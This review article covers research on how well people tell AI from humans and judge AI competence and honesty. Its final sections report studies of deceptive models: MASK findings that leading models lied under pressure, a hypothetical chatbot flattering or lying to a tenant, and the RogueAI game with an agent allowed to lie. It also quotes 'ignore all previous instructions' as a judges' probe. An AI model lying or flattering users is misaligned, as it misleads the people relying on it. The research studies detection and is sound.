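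This is the best result judges achieved in any of these studies, and *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* attributes it to the longer conversations. The prompt is at least as likely an explanation. It told the model to pose as a student, but also to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences", to deny being a robot in a single sentence, and to make frequent grammatical mistakes. Few students write both formally and ungrammatically. Without a persona prompt, GPT-4o did almost as badly against the San Diego students, who spotted it 83% of the time in about four minutes. The New Zealand judges could therefore have achieved most of their success within five minutes. The study can't show whether longer games made judges more accurate, because they made only one error and so their accuracy barely varied.

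### Reading a conversation instead of having one

People often come across AI in conversations they only read, such as an argument between strangers on a forum. Being unable to ask questions seems to make it harder to tell an AI from a human. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) showed people transcripts of earlier Turing tests. These readers were less accurate than the judges who had asked the questions, and below chance overall. Since the readers could see what was said, the judges' advantage probably came from being able to follow up on whatever made them suspicious.

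Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, varied how much there was to read. They took real Reddit discussions and had GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B write artificial ones of the same length and structure, using a simple prompt that described no particular characters. Participants saw the two versions side by side and picked the human one. The 203 people who passed the attention checks made 1,205 choices and were right 61% of the time overall, with 66% for GPT-4o and 56% for Llama.

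The researchers had predicted that longer threads would be easier, but the number of comments had no overall effect (*p* = 0.36). Threads of eight comments were easier than single comments, but by 16 comments accuracy had fallen back to nearly 50%. Only the result for eight comments was statistically significant, so the pattern may be a fluke. If it is real, readers may have got bored before they could benefit from the extra text. *Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of spoken dialogues, also found no significant trend in accuracy as dialogues got longer. Listeners could often identify the machines by their voices, judging even the most convincing English system to be human only 38% of the time, compared with 87% for human speakers.

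### Cues that judges use and cues that work

When judges in the five-minute games explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned how their partner wrote (27% of verdicts) or how the conversation flowed (23%). Many just had a feeling. Their most accurate verdicts were based on how the partner handled questions, such as always asking one back, and on whether the partner lacked knowledge that any AI would have.

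To find out which cues distinguish machines from people, researchers need to measure the text as well as ask the judges. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) did both in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*. They put 786 people into online groups of three that used text chat for ten minutes to work on a task, such as ranking items for winter survival. In most groups, one or two members were AI agents, and nobody mentioned this until the end. Participants then said whether each teammate was human or AI, or that they weren't sure.

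Participants labelled 32% of the AI teammates as AI, and 28% of the human ones, a gap small enough to be chance. They did rate the AI teammates as slightly less humanlike, at 5.1 compared with 5.4 for people on a seven-point scale, but the difference was too weak to change their verdicts. Participants who knew more about AI were no better at telling the two apart.

The next table compares what made participants suspect a teammate with what distinguished the AI teammates in groups of two people and one AI.

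| Feature of a teammate's messages | Effect on being labelled AI | Actual AI teammates |
|---|---|---|
| Quick replies | More likely | No reliable difference |
| Conversational wording | Less likely | More of it |
| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | No detectable effect | Fewer |
| Varied vocabulary | No detectable effect | More varied |
| Positive tone | No detectable effect | More positive |

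Conversational wording misled people because they took it as a sign of a human, but the AI agents used it more than the humans did. Reply speed was also a poor cue, because it depended on settings that anyone could change. The researchers had programmed each agent to check the chat about every 25 seconds and to reply half of the time.

A statistical model using these and similar features picked out the AI teammate in 95% of such groups, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. Removing the features based on timing made no difference. The conversations therefore contained plenty of valid cues, and the participants failed at Funder's last two steps, detection and use. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because the model had learned from labelled examples of the same agents, while the participants had no examples and no reason to look for a machine. They also couldn't have counted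 a teammate's function words while discussing how to survive a winter.

Di Maio and colleagues measured features that are easier to notice. They put 17 people and several small open models into chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time, then everyone had to say which of the others were human. People averaged 5.3 words per message, less than a third of the models' average, and made about twice as many spelling mistakes. Of the models, Qwen2.5-14B made the most spelling mistakes and was the hardest to identify. It was identified 64% of the time, compared with 74% for gpt-oss-20b, which made the fewest. This fits the idea that people look for typos, but with so few participants it could be a coincidence.

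The human judges' overall accuracy was 72%, but only half of the participants they marked as human were human. If both figures count individual guesses, a judge who marked everyone as a machine would have been just as accurate, because most participants were machines. The 72% may therefore reflect very little skill.

Typos and short messages are also the easiest cues to fake. The prompts in the Canterbury study, in Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria's test and in the ten-minute group chats all contained instructions to include mistakes or imperfections of some kind.

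Bouleimen and colleagues looked at how the 58 participants who got at least 80% right said they told AI comments from human ones. Over four-fifths mentioned style, especially a lack of sarcasm or humour and an overly polished tone. Some complained that the AI comments were longer, although the researchers had told the models to match the length of the human ones. Participants judged only about six pairs each, and if everyone had the same 61% chance of getting each pair right, about 50 of the 203 would have scored that high by luck. Most of the 58 may therefore have had no special skill, in which case their explanations only reflect what people generally believe about AI text.

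### What helps judges most

Bonus pay has weaker evidence behind it than the other changes that might make judges more accurate. Only the enhanced test offered a bonus, and it also changed several other things. Jones and Bergen list incentives among the factors still to be tested.

A sound argument for side-by-side comparison is that a judge who knows that exactly one partner is a machine can't make the mistake of suspecting everyone, and has a real person to compare the machine with. In an earlier test by the same two researchers, where each judge had only one partner, judges recognised real people as human 67% of the time, according to Temtsin and colleagues. But the only experiment to compare the two formats with the same model is again the one with the bonus. Comparison clearly isn't enough by itself, because the judges who judged GPT-4.5, rather than a real person, to be the human were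 comparing the two side by side.

The evidence on time is better because several studies varied or recorded conversation length, but longer conversations improved judges' accuracy only slightly or not at all. The largest estimated gain is about ten points, when conversations lasted fifteen minutes rather than five. In the same research, the persona prompt changed judges' accuracy against GPT-4.5 by 37 points.

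Questioning strategy has the best evidence of the four, although it comes mostly from observing judges who chose their own questions. Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half of them. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that models are trained on so much text about experiences such as love and the wind on one's face that they can easily imitate such answers. Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a command such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges tried either, and those who did may already have been better at telling AIs from humans.

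The students' results suggest another approach, which is to ask about shared local knowledge. The students did better than the online workers against every system, perhaps because, as UC San Diego notes, they could ask each other about campus life. A model can know the course list, which the prompt included, but is less likely to know which lunch place has the longest queue. This explanation is uncertain too, because the students did better with nearly every kind of question, including those unrelated to campus.

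Schoolchildren worked out much the same approach by themselves. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), middle-school students at a summer camp played a chat game in which each had an AI double that imitated their writing. After every 100-second round, they voted on who was a machine. They were right 79% of the time on the first day and 87% on the second, even though the doubles had more personal information by then.

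Those scores are less impressive than they look. In a game with three students and three doubles, a student who voted at random for one of the other five would pick a machine 60% of the time, and students could easily recognise the double that claimed to be them. The improvement is also uncertain (*p* = 0.10). The students did clearly change how they played. Messages that tested for something the AI couldn't know rose from 3% to 15% of the total, while random chatter fell from 38% to 9%. One student asked what colour the wall was and how many people were in the chat. The double answered the second question by counting all six players, including the machines.

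Questions like these work because the answer depends on where the partner is, and a machine can't supply it by changing its style. They would be much less useful for judging a stranger online, because the judge can't see the stranger's wall to check the answer. The students had also learned after each game who the machines were. Practice alone may not help. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* notes that judges in San Diego's experiments became less accurate as they played more games, and Jones and Bergen found a significant effect of the number of games only among the online workers. No one has yet randomly assigned some judges to ask such questions and others to make small talk for the same number of minutes, so we don't know how much of the advantage comes from the questions and how much from the people who think of them.

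## Judging an AI's competence from a few answers

Asking about the colour of a wall can reveal that a respondent is a machine, but not whether the machine knows tenancy law. To find that out, users have to judge its answers, and they can easily confuse whether one answer is right with whether the model is good at such questions in general. The woman with the landlord mostly meant the latter when she called the model "smart". Her judgement was a *generalisation*, an inference from answers she had seen to answers she hadn't, and it will be accurate only if the model makes mistakes roughly where she expects them.

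### Telling right answers from wrong ones

People who can't look anything up are only slightly better than chance at recognising a wrong answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 122 Americans 40 questions each, with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The study used three models that are now old. Some participants saw exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o.

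Given one right answer and one wrong one, participants were more confident in the right one 59 to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities for their answers favored the right one 75 to 78% of the time. The models therefore contained useful information about which answers to trust, but very little of it reached participants.

Participants also overestimated how often the models were right, at least on the exam questions. The choice of questions may explain some of this. The researchers picked them to cover the whole range of the models' internal confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63% of them right. Someone who knew how well chatbots usually perform could still have overestimated them on this set. But the choice of questions wouldn't explain why participants were so bad at telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

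Another 179 people saw explanations of different lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind, about nine words long, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. People preferred the right answer to the wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the nine-word version, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In lens model terms, length had high utilisation and no validity. Length also sways people's votes when they choose which response they prefer.

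Readers were much less confident when an explanation opened with "I am not sure." When Steyvers and colleagues counted only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hedging can therefore help people judge an answer if developers tie it to the model's actual uncertainty.

Asking the model how well it will do is not a reliable substitute. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated their chance of success before attempting each of 1,140 programming tasks. All were overconfident, although most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve.

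Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study probably struggled mainly because they didn't know the subjects. Those who saw exam questions also gave their own answers after reading the model's. With GPT-3.5 they got 51% right, compared with 52% for the model alone. Across the exam experiments, participants were right 33% of the time when they overruled the model, which was right on 39% of those questions. Having the source material may not help much without enough time to read it, as the timed judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment showed.

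### From one answer to the next

When a user has checked a person's answer and found it correct, they can often infer a good deal about how that person would do on other questions. Someone who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly add fractions, because people learn the easier skill first and need it for the harder one. A language model didn't learn mathematics in that order, and its abilities may not depend on each other in the same way. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the example of a model that defines "metaphor" correctly but can't reliably identify which texts contain one.

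*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people extrapolate from a single answer. Each participant read a question and estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer it correctly. The participant then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

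For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They treated a right answer about a sitcom, for example, as unrelated to arithmetic. The researchers therefore used a statistical model to find pairs that would change people's minds. The model predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

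Reacting more to mistakes than to right answers is reasonable if you expect a model to be good. If one model gets 95% of some kind of question right and another gets 60%, the better one is only about 1.6 times as likely to give a right answer, but the worse one is eight times as likely to give a wrong answer, so a mistake is stronger evidence of which model you are using.

People misjudge a model when they wrongly assume that one ability implies another. Vafa and colleagues describe two imaginary models, one that can do only arithmetic and one that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model would do better on any ordinary test. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all of mathematics, including the single-variable problems it can't solve, while the user of the first model sticks to arithmetic and gets no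 wrong answers.

Real models showed similar gaps. Llama 2 70B correctly tracked which position each player on a football team had moved to, then failed a nearly identical problem. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a short sum wrong. In both cases, people who saw the right answer had become more confident that the model would answer the other question correctly.

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well people's expectations matched the models' results. For a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely to be right than wrong, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.57, and a small model called Alpaca scored worst, at 0.47. For a user who requires 99% confidence, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4, at 0.392 compared with 0.379. They conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

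That reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. The figures roughly mean that people gave GPT-4 a 62% chance of being right on the questions it failed, and Alpaca a 61% chance on those it failed. The researchers estimated these scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the one-point gap could easily be chance. At this stage, they also used the statistical model's predictions of people's beliefs, not new answers from people. It is safer to conclude that people trusted the two models about equally on the questions each got wrong, even though GPT-4 was much more capable.

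Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models would surely get most of those questions right, and people may have learned more about where models fail. But the habit of inferring one of an AI's abilities from another may be hard to break. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

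### When easy for people is hard for a model

People also seem to assume that whatever is hard for a person is hard for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this *human projection*. They gave 414 school mathematics questions to people and to ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5, another old model. People got 67% right on average and ChatGPT got 82%. Whether ChatGPT got a question right had almost no relation to how hard people found it.

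The researchers then asked 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of answering the easiest questions correctly and 65% for the hardest, but its actual success rate was about the same on both. Predictions about people accounted for 39% of the variation in their results, while predictions about ChatGPT accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in its results. Seeing ChatGPT solve a hard question also raised participants' expectations of it more than seeing it solve an easy one.

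Projection isn't always wrong, though. Dreyfuss and Raux also tested Bard, an early Google chatbot, and it did worse on questions that people found harder. For each additional percentage point of people who failed a question, Bard's success rate fell by about 0.3 points. Participants had assumed a similar drop for ChatGPT, so their predictions would probably have been of some use with Bard.

More recent evidence is also mixed. In *SciPredict* (2026), models were less accurate at predicting the results of scientific experiments that experts rated harder to predict. But *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that the gap between what is hard for people and what is hard for models widened as the models did more reasoning.

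*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that people and models find different tasks difficult. It describes a test that researchers at Google built from questions that are easy for people. Across 19 kinds of task, the rankings of human and model accuracy had a correlation of -0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the models' weakest tasks, though people found them easy. The test exaggerates the mismatch to some extent, because its designers looked for questions that made models fail. Even so, someone who sees a current model solve a logic puzzle learns very little about whether it can count the objects in a photograph.

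Projection also affects how people react to mistakes. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that looked for people near railway tracks. Missing someone who was barely visible lowered its rating by about 30 points, and missing someone a human would easily have seen lowered it by about 12 points more.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the same idea with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, but they showed 905 parents and expectant parents real conversations in which it had misunderstood the question. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install it, or advice on baby food. Other parents had rated both kinds of answer equally useless, but a person might make the first kind of mistake. Participants who saw the second kind lost more trust in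 Dewey, and 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others.

Outside the laboratory, people have to learn from experience where they can trust a model. Dreyfuss and Raux simulated this by having 117 people decide 60 times whether to give a mathematics question to a human or an AI. After each decision, the participants saw whether their choice had succeeded.

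| Type of question | Human success rate | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Hard for people | 23% | 66% |

The best policy was to give the AI only the hard questions. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants had settled on this policy by the end, and 34% used the AI for everything. When the researchers presented the AI as a "black box", the figures were 73% and 15%.

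Sixty decisions are too few to show a gap of 12 points reliably. Someone who tried the human and the AI on 15 easy questions each would often see the AI do at least as well by luck. The mistake also did little harm, since using the AI for everything would give about 13.2 successes over 20 questions instead of 14.4. But both groups faced the same odds, so bad luck can't easily explain the difference between them. Making the AI seem more like a person probably made it harder for participants to notice that it was worse than people at the easy questions.

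### What five questions show

*Humanity's First Exam* also gives an idea of how much a few good answers can hide. Its 544 questions come in 136 groups of four. The questions in a group test the same skill and differ only in details such as names, layout or colours. For example, one question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues put every question to 18 models six times. Their two main scores are accuracy on a single try and how often a model would get all 16 tries right if it answered each question in a group four times.

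The five best models got 96 to 98% of questions right on a single try, but on average they were consistently right for only 86% of the groups. The third column below shows the chance, calculated from the single-try score, that a model gets all five answers right when a user asks it five random questions from the test.

| Model | Right on a single try | Five right out of five | Right on all 16 tries |
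|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 89% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 50% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 15% | 18.6% |

A user who asks Claude Opus 5.5 five questions will most likely get five right answers and may conclude that it can handle simple tasks. But if it is given a simple task in 16 slightly different forms, it has more than a one-in-three chance of failing at least once. If the user puts five questions to both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two will tie about 60% of the time. Astra will come out ahead in only a third of such trials, and Opus in about 7%.

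Five right answers are even weaker evidence that a model is safe to rely on. A model that fails 45% of the time will still get five in a row right about 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 right answers in a row. These figures hold only if the questions are a random sample of what the user will need later, which a user's first five questions rarely are.

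Asking the same question again would expose only some of the failures. If a model had an independent 3% chance of error on every try, it would answer correctly 16 times in a row about 61% of the time. The best models do this much more often because their errors are concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

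The questions that a model always fails can be very hard to predict. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three versions together produced only 11 errors in 324 tries. A user who asked one of those three would have had no warning about the fourth. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use well, because users can't tell where it is weak.

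Users may also overlook the errors. About 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined were near misses, such as a count that was off by one. In 8% of wrong answers, the model had answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. A hurried reader could easily make the same mistake and approve the answer.

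The models' hedging may not help either. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. But Kelly and colleagues didn't check how often the models hedged when they were right, so we can't tell from these figures whether they hedged more when they were wrong.

The test includes only questions that at least one model got wrong during development. This leaves out the truly easy ones, so the scores aren't failure rates for ordinary easy questions. Individual raters got 91% of the original questions right, which is worse than the best models did on a single try. If a person's errors were spread evenly, they would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time. But people's errors are often careless ones that a second look would fix, whereas the models repeated some of their errors on every try.

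### When the mistakes come first

Some users judge a model differently depending on whether they see its correct answers or its mistakes first, although the order shouldn't matter if the model hasn't changed. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) varied this order and found that it affected only users who already knew something about the subject, presumably because the others couldn't recognise the mistakes.

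Early mistakes could make knowledgeable users distrust the system in general, and five participants reported losing trust even as it became more accurate. Early successes had a weaker effect. Of the 28 knowledgeable users who saw correct answers first, 21 said their trust started high and then fell. They noticed the later mistakes, but the good start seems to have kept them from giving up on the system.

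*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found a similar pattern in people who learned after each prediction whether the AI had been right. Their trust generally grew as they saw it predict accurately. Their trust dropped right after they relied on the AI when their own prediction would have been better, and their next prediction was also less accurate.

Both studies used systems older than today's chatbots and required participants to keep going until the end. Real users can leave, which probably makes early distrust last longer than early trust. People who trust a model too much will eventually run into its mistakes because they keep using it, but those who quit after a bad first answer never see the good answers that might have changed their minds.

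### Whether long use corrects the judgment

People who use a model every day should judge it much better than people who have seen only a few answers, because they have a larger sample. The best-known test of that idea comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes the trial, in which experienced programmers worked on real tasks from their own software projects. Fortune reports 16 programmers and 246 tasks. The programmers could use AI for half of the tasks, and most chose the code editor Cursor Pro or Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

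Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with it, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterward, the programmers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster (Dubach, 2026). Months of professional work with the tools had barely changed their estimate.

The programmers were judging how much time AI saved them, which is harder than judging whether its code worked. They needed to know how long each task would have taken without AI, but they did each task only once, so the evidence was never available to them, in Funder's terms. They could see the model produce a page of code in seconds, but the time they then spent correcting it may have been less memorable. A programmer could use AI for years without correcting a wrong estimate of the time it saves.

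The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and by an estimated 4% for the new recruits, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR calls the results an unreliable signal and is redesigning the study.

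By late 2025, then, the tools may have improved enough to make the returning programmers about as much faster as they had believed they were in early 2025. That wouldn't mean that the programmers' judgment had improved.

The programmers did have some idea of where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the second experiment, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. Long experience may therefore be a better guide to which tasks to give a model than to how much time the model saves.

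People's own estimates are now much higher than anything the trials have measured. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, technical workers reported a median threefold increase in speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. According to O'Reilly, the survey had 349 respondents, and METR's research staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more careful because they knew about the earlier trial, or AI may have been less useful in their work.

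The survey's respondents also thought, in retrospect, that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown. The trial involved different people doing different work, and value isn't the same as speed, so both findings could be right, although the survey can't confirm that they are.

In February 2026, METR also tried to estimate time savings from 5,305 records of seven staff members' work with the coding agent Claude Code. It estimated time savings by a factor of about 1.5 to 13. METR used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, so there was still no measured time for comparison.

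### When a few answers are enough

Some decisions don't require a judgment of the model's general competence. If someone needs a formula for one spreadsheet and can check its results against known totals, it hardly matters how good the model is at formulas in general. But a good check has to cover the ways the answer could fail, and the judges' tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment often didn't.

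A few answers can also separate two systems that differ greatly in ability. If a user asks GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite five random questions from *Humanity's First Exam*, Astra will score higher about 81% of the time and lower only about 2% of the time. Harder questions may work better for comparing strong models, because two models that both get nearly everything right will usually tie. The questions should still resemble the work the user has in mind, since a model that is better at one kind of task may not be better at another.

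Expertise helps mainly because an expert can see that an answer is wrong. A tenancy lawyer also knows which questions about leases people often get wrong. These advantages don't extend beyond the lawyer's field. The lawyer also has to spend time checking the answers, which the lawyers studied by Yang and colleagues often didn't do.

One wrong answer can be enough to reject a model for work in which errors are costly. If a pharmacist wants a model to copy doses from handwritten notes and it misreads one of the first five, the pharmacist doesn't need a precise estimate of its error rate to reject it. A model that misread one note in a hundred would make a mistake in the first five only about 5% of the time.

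## Judging an AI's honesty from a short conversation

A model is honest if what it says matches what it would otherwise report as true, and if it doesn't create a false impression in some other way, such as by leaving things out. Honesty is different from correctness, which researchers usually call accuracy. If a model misreads a dose, it has made a mistake, and the pharmacist has no reason to call it dishonest. A dishonest model can also answer nearly every question correctly until it has a reason not to.

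Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured accuracy and honesty separately. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that researchers first find out what a model takes to be true, then pressure it to say something else and check whether it contradicts itself. In some of the roughly 1,500 examples, the model privately receives facts and encouragement to tell the user a different story. Others test whether it will stick to a falsehood it has already told. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more often correct but no more honest, and that many of the leading models of early 2025 lied when pressed. A run of correct answers is therefore weak evidence that a model is honest.

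### Four reasons for one false sentence

Suppose the woman with the landlord asks a letting agency's chatbot how long he has to return her deposit, and mentions that she thinks it is 60 days. The chatbot confirms this, but the legal limit is 30. It may have learned the wrong number, or it may have guessed without saying so. It may have agreed with her because users like agreement. Or the agency may have instructed it to discourage tenants from complaining early, in which case it is lying. She can't tell from the reply which of these happened, because it is the same in all four cases.

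| Reason for the answer "60 days" | What the same model would say in other conditions |
|---|---|
| Error | 60 days, however anyone asks |
| Guess stated too firmly | Different numbers on different tries |
| Flattery | 30 days to someone who hasn't suggested 60 |
| Lie | 30 days without the agency's instructions |

She could rule out some of these by opening a few new chats and asking the question neutrally, which would probably expose a guess or flattery. An error and a lie would still look alike, because the agency's instructions apply to every chat on its site. She would have to read the instructions or ask the same model somewhere else to tell them apart.

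Researchers who build automatic lie detectors also need more than the reply itself to label it a lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie only if someone had instructed the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right, neither of which is visible in the reply.

People who know that an assistant is unreliable still can't tell why. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed reasoning puzzles with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to say false things. For some students, it argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and they saw the correct answer after each one. Afterwards, they rated two explanations for its false statements on a scale from 1 (least likely) to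 7 (most likely). On average, they gave 5.7 to the statements being accidental and 5.9 to someone having told the assistant to mislead them.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling ignorance from malice. That is true, but it may be a little harsh on the students. Little in the conversations could have settled the question, so the students were sensible to rate the two explanations about equally likely.

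### What catches human liars

People are barely better than chance at telling whether other people are lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether 4,435 others were lying. The judges had no special training or equipment, and most of their judgments came from briefly meeting or watching a stranger. They were right 54% of the time, while guessing would normally give 50%.

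Judges recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, and believed the other 53%. Because of this tendency to believe, called *truth bias*, a judge's overall score depends on how many of the statements are lies.

Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. The National Communication Association notes that police officers do no better than college students, and that training in nonverbal communication helps little. One reason is that people wrongly expect liars to fidget and avoid eye contact. Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they badly want to be believed, which is a problem for an honest person under suspicion. They also found that people are better at judging lies they can hear than lies they can only see. A chatbot's user has only words to go on, so fidgeting can't mislead her. But people tend to assume that whoever they are talking to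 is honest, and they may well assume this of a friendly chatbot too.

The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains truth bias with his *truth-default theory*, which holds that people passively believe what others tell them. This usually serves them well because most of what people say is honest, but it also makes them miss many lies. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, name evidence and confessions as the two best ways to detect deception.

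Strategic questions can help expose a lie. An employer who has already seen a restaurant receipt can ask an employee where he had dinner before she reveals what she knows. If his answer contradicts the receipt, she has a reason to doubt him that doesn't depend on his demeanor. The *verifiability approach* holds that honest people volunteer details that someone could check, while liars prefer details that nobody can. This may not carry over to language models, which can supply the name and date of an invented court case as easily as those of a real one. Asking for checkable details still helps a user who then checks them, because it is easy to look up whether a case exists.

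Knowing theories of deception hardly helps in detecting lies without evidence. Markowitz and Levine gave four language models 700 written statements, including courtroom testimony, hotel reviews and interviews with students who denied cheating. The models judged each statement by the principles of seven theories of deception, sometimes with access to passages from each theory's main publications. They were right in 54.6% of 39,200 judgments, almost exactly the human rate, and the passages made no difference. The theories mainly changed how often the models called statements true, from 32% of the time with the verifiability approach to 88% with truth-default theory.

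### One honest agent and one with permission to lie

An Italian game tested how well people detect a dishonest AI when they can question it but can't check its answers. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes how visitors to a science festival played detectives and questioned two AI agents about an invented crime. Both agents ran on GPT-4.1. The honest one had instructions to always tell the truth. The other was guilty and was allowed to lie but didn't have to. Players could ask each agent up to four questions and then chose which one to shut off.

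In one of the three stories, someone has sent an insulting email from a festival's account. In another, a university chatbot has stolen bank passwords to buy a small supercomputer. The third is about a superhero and a villain disguised as him, so both agents claim to be the superhero.

Over three days, visitors completed 415 games and picked the deceptive agent in 235 (56.6%). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 61%, so the players probably did slightly better than chance. That interval treats every game as independent, but visitors shared a computer and could replay a story, so some games may have come from the same people.

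The result is close to the 54% for human liars, even though the players, like judges in a side-by-side Turing test, knew that exactly one of the two was the target. This gave them an advantage that a user talking to a single chatbot doesn't have.

Players who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time, no better than those who stopped earlier, who were right about 57% of the time. Accuracy was highest among players who asked six questions, but there were only 36 such games. As in the five-minute Turing tests, players decided when to stop, which could hide some benefit from the extra questions. The game also didn't test whether asking many more than eight questions would help.

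What the players asked made little difference either.

| Type of question | Share of games | Correct when used | Correct when not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct accusation | 37% | 50.6% | 60.2% |
| Specific fact of the case | 43% | 52.8% | 59.5% |
| What the other agent would say | 7% | 57.1% | 56.6% |

Accusing an agent of lying may have backfired by giving it a chance to deny it convincingly. Players may also have turned to accusations when they had no better evidence. By a rough calculation, the gap for accusations would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and the gap for specific facts about 17%.

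Asking about facts didn't help because the players had no evidence to check the answers against, and evidence is supposed to be the best way to catch a liar. A player who asked about the access logs, for example, had no logs to look at. Both agents had the same description of the crime, and everything else was invented. About two-thirds of the players asked both agents much the same questions, which is a good way to find contradictions, but a contradiction between two suspects doesn't show which of them is lying.

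### The cues the players missed

The deceptive agent did behave differently, as Candussio and colleagues found when they compared 2,269 answers.

| Feature of an answer | Honest agent | Deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Answers containing a hedge, such as "perhaps" | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Question marks per answer | 0.12 | 0.36 |

A statistical model that used these features and the number of ellipses identified the deceptive agent in 75.6% of games. Candussio and colleagues call this a simple heuristic based on helpfulness, brevity and hedging, which is somewhat misleading. They didn't measure helpfulness directly, and the model's weights for the cues were fitted to other games with the right answers supplied, practice the players didn't have. Players could have accused whichever agent used fewer words, but that rule was right in 60.8% of games, only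 about 17 more out of 415 than the players got right.

The most useful cue, asking questions back, may also come from the instructions. In all three stories, the deceptive agent's prompt told it to divert the conversation if the detective asked about the crime itself. Someone who answers a question with a question is often diverting the conversation, so the statistical model may partly have detected the effect of that instruction. An AI that lies for some other reason may not ask questions back.

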